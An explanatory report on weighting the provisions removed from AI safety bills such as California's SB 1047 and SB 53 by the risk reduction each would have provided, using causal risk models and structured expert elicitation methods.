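# Weighting the provisions lost from AI laws by how much risk they would have reduced

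## Why counting deleted clauses misleads

The dilution of a law is the protective effect lost between an earlier text and a later one. Few bills become law as their sponsors wrote them. Committees narrow them, companies ask for exemptions, and a second chamber or a governor demands changes, so the final text may lack duties that the first draft contained. This has happened repeatedly to laws on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021. Commentators mostly list or count the deleted clauses, but neither method shows how much less harm the law will prevent.

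Estimating how much risk reduction an AI law has lost requires a baseline and a unit. The baseline is the earlier version of the text to compare with the later one. The unit is the provision, a part of the law that serves one function, such as a testing duty, an audit duty, a definition or an enforcement power.

### How the texts change

The European Commission drafts EU laws, the Council (the governments of the member states) and the European Parliament each propose amendments, and the three then negotiate a final text. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) compares the rival versions of one article midway through that process. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 allowed a "high-risk" AI system only if every risk that remained after precautions was "acceptable". The paper argues that this rule was unworkable. This matters for measuring dilution, because an amendment that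 softens a strict-sounding duty can remove very little protection if the duty would not have worked.

American state bills can also change late in the legislative process. California's SB 53 first passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0. In its analysis that September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill since the committee last approved it. Two days later, the Senate accepted the new version by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). In New York, a bill's text can change even after both chambers have passed it, because the governor may sign it on the understanding that the legislature will later adopt agreed "chapter amendments".

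Five laws and bills come up repeatedly from here on. The four American ones concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

- California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to follow a safety protocol and undergo yearly audits; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.
- California's SB 53, its narrower successor, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents; Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.
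- New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 subject to chapter amendments, imposes broadly similar duties.
- The EU AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, regulates AI by level of risk and has a separate set of rules for general-purpose models.
- Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first American law to mandate annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a law firm's summary.

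### The kinds of provision

Laws on frontier models draw on a common stock of provisions.

- Risk assessment and testing. The developer must examine a model for dangerous capabilities, usually before release, and explain or apply safeguards that match the findings.
- Third-party audit. Someone outside the company checks whether the developer does what the law, or its own protocol, requires.
- Incident reporting. The developer must tell an agency about serious events within a deadline, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.
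- Security and internal-use controls. The developer must guard the files that hold a trained model's parameters against theft, and manage the risks of using a model inside the company before any release. (Engineers call those parameters "weights"; they have nothing to do with the weights of provisions.)
- Whistleblower protection and disclosure. Employees may report dangers without retaliation, and the company must publish documents about its models and safety practices.
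- Definitions. These settle which developers, models and events the law reaches. SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.
- Enforcement powers. These settle who may sue, at what point, and for how much.

Definitions and enforcement powers determine how much every duty in the law reduces risk, even though they impose no duties themselves. Counting deleted clauses gives each of them the same weight as any other clause.

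### What a count gets wrong

Count-based retention is the number of surviving clauses divided by the number of clauses in the baseline text. Suppose a bill has ten clauses and two rival amendments have been proposed. The weights below are illustrative assumptions. Each is the share of the bill's possible risk reduction that one clause provides, and they sum to 100%.

| Clause | Weight (illustrative) | Amendment A | Amendment B |
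|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 25% | deleted | kept |
| Independent annual audit | 20% | deleted | kept |
| Security of model files | 15% | deleted | kept |
| Incident reporting | 10% | kept | kept |
| Whistleblower protection | 8% | kept | kept |
| Published safety framework | 8% | kept | kept |
| Transparency report for each release | 6% | kept | deleted |
| Yearly review of the framework | 4% | kept | deleted |
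| Contact point for the public | 2% | kept | deleted |
| List of languages the model supports | 2% | kept | deleted |
| Survives, by count | | 70% | 60% |
| Survives, by weight | | 40% | 86% |

Amendment A removes three clauses that held 60% of the weight, so only 40% of the protection is left, but a count of clauses puts the share left at 70%. Amendment B removes 14% of the protection, but it looks worse in a count because it deletes four clauses. Counting clauses therefore misstates the size of each loss and would lead a supporter of the bill to fight the wrong amendment.

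The weighted figure comes from the additive formula for retained value, R:

R = sum of the weights of the surviving provisions ÷ sum of the weights of all provisions in the baseline text

For Amendment A that is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.40. Counting clauses is the same formula with every clause weighted equally. An analyst who counts is therefore still assigning weights, and implausibly gives a list of supported languages the same weight as an audit.

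If an amendment deletes k of n clauses, the count gives 1 − k/n. If the deleted clauses hold a share D of the total weight, R is 1 − D. The count therefore overstates what survives by D − k/n, which is positive whenever the deleted clauses are heavier than average. The difference is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 for Amendment A and 0.14 − 0.40 = −0.26 for Amendment B, so the count understates what survives Amendment B.

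Counting deleted clauses can understate or overstate how much a bill was diluted, and the direction of the error has to be worked out case by case. Companies have most reason to lobby against the clauses that bind them hardest, so counts should usually understate dilution, but the clauses that alarm opponents are not always the ones that would have reduced risk. The history of California's SB 1047 includes examples of both. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, says that a late amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic significantly reduced the bill's protective power. The amendment let the state's attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Opponents fought just as loudly over a clause that put safety documents under penalty of perjury. The legislature dropped that clause too, but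 the commentary says the change might not make much difference, since prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win them even more rarely.

Counting also misleads because nobody agrees on what one clause is. The California committee's 13 changes include the loss of independent audits as one item, the narrowing of "various definitions" as another, and a bundle of exemptions as a third. A different analyst could split the same amendments into 10 items or 25. The committee's summary of the bill has 34 numbered points. Six of them describe CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, and one covers the duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Counting those points would give the computing cluster about six times as much weight as the reporting deadline.

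Counting deleted clauses can miss losses caused by rewording. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a California bill on disclosure of AI training data, in which committee amendments changed the required disclosure from "a description" to "a high-level summary" and narrowed the definition of artificial intelligence. These amendments deleted no clauses, so a count would show no loss. A count can also overstate losses. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the enacting clause, the formula that opens a statute. A clause-by-clause comparison with the previous version would make the bill appear to have lost everything, whatever the new text contained.

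A partial fix for weakened wording is to give each duty a strength score between 0 (absent) and 1 (full strength) and multiply its weight by that score. If an amendment cut the testing clause in the table to half strength (again an illustrative assumption), the bill would lose 12.5 points instead of 0 or 25. Strength scores also account for provisions that have little practical effect. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes California's SB 813, under which organisations can earn an official designation as verifiers of AI systems, but no developer is obliged to hire one. A checklist would credit SB 813 with an audit provision, even though its strength as an audit duty is close to zero.

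The additive formula still needs two corrections, each of which can change the result substantially. It treats each provision's effect as independent, when some provisions achieve little alone but a lot together. It also has no good way to represent definitions and enforcement powers, which scale the effect of all the duties at once. Both corrections come later in the report.

R is a ratio between the risk reductions of two texts, so it doesn't measure how safe either would make us. An R of 0.40 means that the later law reduces risk 40% as much as the earlier one would have, which may be a large fraction of a small effect. Safety also depends on precautions that developers take for their own reasons. According to the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in a database of AI governance documents, "collective safety will depend in part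 on frontier developers taking due care". Laws also have purposes other than reducing risk, so CalCompute may be an excellent idea and still have almost no weight here.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which suits the formula. However, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act bans some practices no matter how improbable the harm, because of their effect on fundamental rights. Weighting provisions by expected harm would undervalue these bans. This is less of a problem for frontier-model laws, whose stated target is catastrophe. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

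### Existing attempts to measure dilution

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate, using weights elicited from experts, of how much protection an AI law lost between two versions. Most accounts describe the loss in words. Transformer's news article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls SB 53 a "watered-down" bill. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, is more informative because it goes through that bill's amendments passage by passage. For instance, the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, and new wording spares them responsibility for copies in other people's hands. thezvi reads this wording as what the bill had always meant, so on that reading the change removed no protection. But readers can't add such judgments into a total.

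*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a survey in which 272 experts judged the severity and likelihood of 24 categories of AI risk over three rounds, and compares their concerns with what American federal documents cover. This gives something like weights for harms, but not for provisions, because a document can address a risk without reducing it.

The most similar work is *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), which scores the text of AI policies against five goals, one of which is safety and security. Within that goal, testing and evaluation has a weight of 25%. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight have 15% each, and whistleblower protection, third-party audits and protection from physical harm have 10% each. The commercial language models tested as scorers give each item a mark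 from 0 to 100, and the goal's score is the sum of each mark times its weight. This is the same arithmetic as the additive formula with strength scores.

Carvão and colleagues set the weights by judgment, informed by the dominant themes in 91 policies and by expert interviews, and they state that the tool measures a policy's alignment with a goal, not its effectiveness. This is a serious limitation for measuring dilution, and the weighting may also be circular. If legislatures habitually strip audits out of bills, few enacted laws will require audits, and weights based partly on those laws will make the loss of an audit look minor. The safety rubric also has no line for enforcement, although one of the interviewed experts suggested adding one to every rubric.

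Those interviews point to a problem for any weighted method. The team spoke to 24 specialists for about half an hour each, and the specialists found the weights too abstract to critique. They could say whether a line belonged in the rubric, but not whether audits deserved 10% or 20%, because that question gives an expert nothing to reason from. Someone who knows the field might do better with narrower questions, such as how often an outside auditor would notice that a developer had skipped a safety test, and what would probably happen next if nobody noticed. Answering these requires an account of how the harm comes about and where in the sequence each provision acts.

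## Tracing a provision to the harm it prevents

A provision reduces risk only by changing what someone does. A duty to test models before release stops no attack by itself. It may lead a developer to run tests it would otherwise have skipped. The tests may reveal that the model can help people write malware, and the developer may then add safeguards or delay the release, which makes a successful attack less likely. To find a weight for the duty, an analyst estimates each of those changes in turn:

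1. How much more often do developers carry out the practice because the law requires it?
2. How much does the practice change the probability of one step on the path to harm?
3. How much does that step change the probability of the harm, or its size?

The last answer is the provision's cut in risk. Dividing it by the sum of the cuts for all the provisions gives the weight.

### A chain with three steps

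In this example, a harm occurs only if three things go wrong. A developer releases a model without noticing that it has a dangerous capability. The safeguards then fail to stop someone from misusing it, and the response comes too late to prevent serious damage. The probabilities below are illustrative assumptions. Each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so the probability of harm is their product.

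| Duties in the law (illustrative figures) | Undetected capability | Failed safeguards | Late response | Probability of harm | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.060 | |
| Testing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Incident reporting | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.036 |

The two separate cuts add up to 0.042, but the duties together achieve only 0.036. Testing halves the number of cases that ever need a response, so a faster response has half as many cases to help with, and its cut shrinks from 0.012 to 0.006. (Other pairs of provisions achieve more together than apart, which a later section takes up.)

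The separate cuts give testing a weight of 0.030 ÷ 0.042, or 71%, and reporting 29%. If a legislature deleted the reporting duty from a bill that had both, the additive formula would give a retained value R of 0.71, but running the chain for each version of the bill gives 0.030 ÷ 0.036, or 0.83. The weights are a convenient summary of the causal model, so the model's result is more reliable where the two differ.

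Some errors in the chain do not change the weights. If safeguards failed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, every probability of harm in the table would double and both weights would stay the same. When all the provisions act on one path, the analyst needs good figures for the steps that the provisions change, but rough figures are enough for the other steps.

### What the law adds to voluntary practice

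The fall from 0.4 to 0.2 rests on a guess about what developers would do anyway. Additionality is the part of a safety practice that happens only because the law requires it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a dangerous capability escapes notice 60% of the time when a developer tests poorly and 10% of the time when it tests adequately. If 40% of developers test adequately without a law, the average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. If the duty raises their share to 80%, the average is 0.2. In general:

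change in the step = (share who comply with the duty − share who would do it anyway) × (effect of the practice on the step)

Here that is (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.2. Now suppose that 70% of developers already test adequately. The step starts at 0.25, the duty brings it to the same 0.2, and the probability of harm falls from 0.0375 to 0.03. This cut of 0.0075 is a quarter of the earlier one. The duty to test therefore gets much less weight, even though testing works as well as before.

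AI developers already do some of what the new laws require. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley, reviewed the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had one. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, had promised a framework but not yet published it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published nor promised one. A duty to publish a framework therefore adds little at companies that already do so and potentially a lot at the others, if the law covers them.

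Companies can also drop voluntary practices. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed to treat a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. The company later removed that measure, and the Berkeley team does not know why. A duty that changes nothing at first may still prevent this kind of retreat, so the right baseline is what developers would do without it over the life of the law. That is harder to estimate than current practice, but using current practice instead tends to undervalue duties that companies already meet.

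### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Paths to harm branch and share causes, so a single chain is rarely enough to describe them. Safety engineers have long mapped them with diagrams such as fault trees and event trees. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of these diagrams to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

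A fault tree begins with one unwanted outcome and works backwards through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. The analyst assigns a probability to each of the lowest-level causes, then calculates the probability of the outcome and finds the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that can cause it.

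The three-step chain is a fault tree with one AND gate. Now add another route to the same harm: someone steals the model's files and runs it without safeguards (probability 0.04, illustrative), and the response again comes too late. The tree has two minimal cut sets, and a late response belongs to both. If the two routes arise independently, the probability of harm is

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.04)] ≈ 0.078

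where 0.12 is the chance that a capability goes undetected and the safeguards fail. The reporting duty now cuts the probability of harm by about 0.016 instead of 0.012, because a faster response also helps against thieves. The testing duty cuts slightly less than before, about 0.029. Testing's weight falls from 71% to 65%, though neither duty has changed. An analyst who draws only the paths that one provision addresses will overrate that provision.

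An event tree works forwards from a single event, branching wherever a safeguard may work or fail. The analyst specifies the starting event, the order of the safeguards and the probability that each one works, and gets a probability for every outcome. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company releasing a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

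This makes event trees useful for provisions that shrink a harm without preventing it. In the three-step chain there is also a 0.06 chance that safeguards fail but the response comes in time. If such a contained incident does a tenth of the full damage (also an illustrative figure), the reporting duty cuts expected damage by 0.011, measured in units of one full-scale harm. That is down from 0.012 because the duty turns disasters into incidents that still do some damage. The testing duty cuts expected damage by 0.033, up from 0.030, because it prevents both disasters and contained incidents.

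Engineers sometimes join the two trees around a central event to make a bow-tie diagram. Touzet and colleagues draw one for humans losing control of a powerful AI agent. Measures to prevent the event are on the left, including red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Measures to limit its consequences are on the right, including shutdown protocols and incident response. Most duties in frontier-model laws have an obvious place in such a diagram, with testing on the left and incident reporting mainly on the right.

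A Bayesian network can represent a cause that affects several steps at once, which trees do poorly. It is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes it influences. The analyst supplies the arrows, a starting probability for every node without a cause in the diagram, and a table for each remaining node that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. The network calculates a probability for every node and updates them when someone enters new evidence.

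To see why a shared cause matters, suppose half of developers are careful and half are careless. The illustrative probabilities for the three steps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 at a careful developer, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 at a careless one. The averages are still 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, as before. But the probability of harm is 0.006 for the careful developer and 0.21 for the careless one, which averages to 0.108, nearly double the original 0.06. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because it ignores that the same companies are more likely to fail at every step.

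This changes the weights a lot. A testing duty that brings careless developers down from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the average for that step to 0.2, as in the table, but now cuts the probability of harm by 0.07 instead of 0.03. A duty that only careful developers obey can cut it by at most 0.003, even if their testing becomes perfect.

In the same example, developers that test thoroughly will have fewer incidents partly because they are careful about everything else, so comparing their records with those of other companies would overstate the effect of testing. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, also worked out rules for predicting the effect of deliberately changing a variable. A new law is such a change, and an analyst should estimate its effect accordingly.

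### Putting numbers on an attack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed procedure so far for putting numbers on such diagrams. The team, at the research organisation SaferAI, wanted to estimate how much large language models (LLMs) add to the damage from cyberattacks. They calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much damage it does. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

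They first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. Their lists yield 560 combinations. They discard implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favour those with a historical record, while keeping a few new ones. They then break each scenario into steps, much as in a fault tree, until an expert could reasonably estimate each step. A finer breakdown misses attack routes that nobody wrote down, which an expert judging a whole stage of an attack would allow for.

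The team next builds a baseline without AI from incident reports, case studies and historical rates. One cybersecurity expert reviews each baseline. To test the review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with their stated reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring at best, since the test involved one reviewer and the team had warned him that some values might be false.

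To estimate what AI adds, the team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of what a model can do. They rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five levels. For each level, they ask experts to assume that an LLM can reliably solve tasks up to that difficulty but no harder, and to estimate how likely a given type of attacker with access to that LLM would be to complete a given step. Experts give a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range, then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. The team also tried using LLMs in place of the experts, and the LLMs' estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups.

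Finally, the team combines the estimates in a Bayesian network built from tree-like parts. The network multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all succeed and combines alternative routes as in an OR gate. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value for every parameter from the experts' ranges and calculates the result. The output is a range of annual damage, which supports statements such as "there is an X% chance that losses exceed $Y". In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the same group applied the procedure to a set of cyberattack scenarios, but ran the full expert study for only one and used LLM estimates to extend coverage.

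### Scenarios or thresholds

The Berkeley team proposes using Bayesian networks differently, to estimate the probability that the overall danger has crossed a line society should not tolerate. Jackson and Raman worked on that proposal, and Murray worked on SaferAI's. All three contributed to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares the two approaches.

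| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One attacker, target and method at a time | The variables that together decide whether a threat crosses a risk threshold |
| Result | Range of expected damage per year | Probability that the risk has crossed the threshold |
| Main use | Finding the steps where a defence would help most | Triggering a response, such as a pause in deployment or an audit |
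| Defences | Part of the estimate for each step | Nodes of their own |
| Weak points | Covers only the chosen scenarios and assumes many parameters are independent | Cannot represent feedback loops, and its tables can grow exponentially as nodes gain causes |

Jackson and colleagues argue that different questions need different models, and that finding out which measures work best requires a model of the causal paths through which they reduce risk. Weighting provisions is a question of that type. The scenario approach is useful here because it sets out concrete steps, and the threshold approach because it treats defences as variables an analyst can switch on and off. A small network built around one scenario would combine these advantages. It would be a modest extension of SaferAI's method, which already uses a Bayesian network to add up its estimates.

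The workshop was also somewhat encouraging for anyone who needs only relative values. Two models may disagree widely about annual damage and still rank three interventions in the same order, which Jackson and colleagues treat as a good sign. Because R is a ratio, calculating it doesn't require a correct estimate of total damage.

### Where the numbers are weakest

Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can list the ways a system may fail. This is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI model that people use in settings nobody planned for. Because any set of scenarios leaves out some possible failures, workshop participants thought that many current risk estimates amount to lower bounds.

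Leaving out unforeseen dangers also biases the weights given to provisions. A scenario-based model captures most of the value of duties that address specific, known dangers. It will tend to give too little weight to whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which are worth having partly because they bring unexpected problems to light. An analyst should state this bias next to the result.

Data are scarce, and adding detail to a risk model makes the shortage worse. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Murray and colleagues add that their method probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme events account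 for much of the damage. That is a problem when assessing frontier-model laws, which are mostly about extreme events. The scenario that SaferAI's reviewer checked was ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, which is very different from the mass-casualty incidents that SB 53 addresses.

Validating a risk model is harder still. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but no one has a record of AI catastrophes, which the modeling is meant to help prevent. Researchers can run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help, and compare the results with the experts' guesses for one step. They can also vary each input to see whether the conclusions hold. They may find errors in the risk model this way, but they cannot confirm that the whole chain is right. SaferAI's estimates also cover only a single year, while a statute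 may stay in force for decades.

### Where the law enters the model

SaferAI's parameters describe attackers, attempts, steps and damage. None of them describes a legal duty. The defensive nodes in the Berkeley proposal represent controls and capabilities, not the rules that might lead a company to adopt them. An analyst who wants to weight provisions has to add the law, and can do so with two nodes ahead of the step concerned:

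provision → developer's conduct → step in the attack → harm

The provision node has one state for each version of the text, such as absent, weakened or full strength. The conduct node holds the additionality estimate. In the testing example, 40% of developers test adequately when the duty is absent and 80% when it is at full strength. Suppose a weakened duty raises the share to only 60% (all figures are illustrative). The probability of undetected capabilities is then 0.3 and the probability of harm is 0.045. The weakened duty therefore cuts the probability of harm by 0.015, half as much as the full-strength duty. A strength score of 0.5 from the previous section now stands for half the change in conduct that the full-strength duty would bring.

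Other provisions enter the SaferAI model at different points.

| Provision | Conduct it may change | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Whether the developer finds and restricts a dangerous capability | Success rate of the steps that the model would help with |
| Security of model files | How well the developer guards against theft | Number of attackers who can use the model without safeguards |
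| Incident reporting | How soon agencies learn of an attack | Attempts per attacker and damage per attack |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether employees reveal that a company skipped its tests | Conduct nodes of the other duties |
| Definitions and enforcement powers | Which developers comply, and how fully | Every conduct node at once |

The additive formula handles the provisions in the last two rows badly because they have no step of their own in the attack.

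Finding numbers for the added nodes is harder than adding them. SaferAI's benchmarks can inform the later part of the chain because they measure what an AI model can do, but they don't measure how a company responds to a statute. Estimates of the share of developers who would test adequately, with and without a duty, have to come from people who know the companies or from industries that already have a comparable duty.

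## How to elicit weights from experts

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts and combining them. Asking a panel how important each provision is and dividing 100 points accordingly is quick but produces poor weights, because "important" doesn't refer to any particular change in the law.

### Why importance is the wrong question

The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* illustrates the problem with the example of buying a family car. The buyers give safety a heavy weight because it matters a great deal to them, but its weight should be small if every car on their list is about equally safe, since safety then can't help them choose. Experts can make the same mistake when they weight a bill's provisions. Almost everyone would call testing important, but a duty to test adds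 little where developers already test well.

Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, argue that importance weights have no mathematical definition. In an additive formula, a weight is the gain in total value when one item moves from its worst level to its best and everything else stays the same. In swing weighting, experts judge the value of that move directly. For a provision, the worst level is absence and the best is full strength, meaning the clause as written in the baseline text.

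The weights experts give depend on how they are asked. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that weights from direct ratios, or from the analytic hierarchy process (which compares criteria in pairs), responded significantly less to the size of the range than swing weights did. Explaining swing weights once isn't enough. Parnell and Trainor found that students say they understand them, then go back to judging importance when they rate something familiar. A facilitator working with AI policy specialists should expect the same and read out both ends of the swing before every judgment.

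### Weighting three provisions

Suppose a bill contains three duties. The expert imagines a law with none of them and picks the one that would reduce risk most if added at full strength. That change, called a swing, gets 100 points. The expert then rates the other two swings against it, so a swing worth half as much gets 50. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights. The points below are illustrative.

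| Move from absent to full strength | Raw points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 100 | 0.50 |
| Independent annual audit | 60 | 0.30 |
| Incident reporting within 15 days | 40 | 0.20 |
| Total | 200 | 1.00 |

The audit and the reporting duty together have 100 points, as many as testing alone. To check these points, the facilitator can ask whether the expert would rather have testing or the other two provisions together. If the expert clearly prefers one option, the points need revising.

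Suppose the baseline text had required an audit only every three years, and the expert thinks an audit that infrequent is worth half as much. The audit gets 30 points, the total falls to 170, and the weights become roughly 0.59, 0.18 and 0.24, so the audit now ranks below incident reporting. An expert rating importance would probably have given "audits" the same mark in both cases.

If a later text weakens the audit clause, the analyst should keep the original weights and lower the clause's strength score. With the audit at half strength, the retained value R is 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.85. An analyst who also cut the audit's weight to 0.18, and raised the other weights to keep the total at 1, would get 0.91 and understate the loss.

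Parnell and Trainor also describe a way for a group to assign weights. Each member spreads 100 points over the items, and those with unusual answers explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on a ranking, then votes on points that follow that ranking and averages them. If disagreements remain, the analyst records them and checks whether they change the conclusion.

That procedure leaves no record of anyone's reasons, so the two authors prefer a grid with importance along the top and range of variation down the side. Each item goes into a cell, and an item that is high on both must get more weight than any other. For provisions, the top can show how much the practice reduces harm, and the side can show how much more of the practice the duty brings about (its additionality). An expert who puts testing in the top row then has to explain why companies wouldn't test anyway.

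Swing weighting assumes that the value of one item doesn't depend on another. The UK government advises analysts to watch for stakeholders who answer "it depends", since that may reveal a causal link between criteria. Experts will often give this answer about provisions. In the three-step chain of the previous section, a reporting duty was worth half as much once a testing duty was in place. The question put to experts must therefore state which other provisions are in force.

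### Four procedures for a panel

Experts can assign points quickly. Estimating probabilities for each link in a causal model takes much longer, but it gives them something concrete to reason about, and the analyst can derive weights from the estimates. With either method, one person's number is weak evidence, because people give ranges that are too narrow, stay close to the first figure they hear, and defer to whoever is most senior. Four established procedures deal with these biases in different ways.

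The oldest is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. It runs in rounds:

1. Every expert reads the same briefing and privately sends in an estimate with written reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the estimates, the points of disagreement and the arguments for outlying answers.
3. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

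Anonymity in a Delphi study protects a junior expert who disagrees with a famous one, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. Answers can also converge because people are tired or want to conform, so the organisers should keep the first-round estimates, which show how much the experts disagreed before they heard from each other. Delphi is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

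In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts study the question and answer it alone, discuss their answers, then answer again in private, and the analyst combines the second set of answers. The discussion is meant to uncover misread questions and missing evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. To counter overconfidence, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies within the range.

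Experts will state different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 10 to 45, with a best guess of 25, and is 60% confident in the range. To reach 80%, the analyst multiplies each endpoint's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives a range of 5 to about 52.

SaferAI's ransomware study used IDEA and shows what to expect from real panels. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline every estimate should have started from, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI capability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as a cautious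 outlier should. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than probabilities did, which is a reason to ask for shares and probabilities wherever possible.

Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, for panels that meet in person or on a call. The experts train on a practice question and review a shared dossier of evidence. Each expert then privately writes down the plausible limits of the quantity, its median (the value it is equally likely to be above or below) and its quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves together. After a discussion, the group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial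 observer would hold after hearing the debate. The facilitator reads back some of its implications ("this means a 1 in 20 chance of more than 60%"), and the group adjusts it.

Having experts write down their weights before the discussion limits anchoring, and the imaginary observer lets them compromise without giving up their own views. But the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and a confident speaker can still sway the group, which is worrying when some panel members have an interest in the bill.

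In the classical model that Roger Cooke set out in 1991, the analyst tests the experts instead. Besides the real questions, the experts answer calibration questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each question they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These create four bins, and for a well-calibrated expert the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did. The information score measures how tightly the expert's percentiles cluster compared with a flat spread over the plausible range.

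An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and is zero if their calibration score falls below a cutoff. These weights apply to experts, not provisions. This illustration uses three invented experts who each answered ten questions, assumed information scores, and a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight on expert |
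|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0 |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the true value fell outside them six times out of ten. A simple average would still give C a third of the weight.

### Does weighting the experts help?

Cooke and his colleagues have re-analysed dozens of studies that used the method. When they scored the combined answers on the same questions that had set the weights, performance weighting almost always beat equal weighting. Critics objected that this test is too easy, since the weights already reflect the answers. It is fairer to set the weights on some of the calibration questions and score the combined answers on the rest, but the advantage then shrinks. Performance weighting still gives much narrower ranges, but it is less well calibrated than an equal average.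 In most studies it scores higher on a measure that multiplies calibration by narrowness, so which method is better depends partly on how much one values a narrow range.

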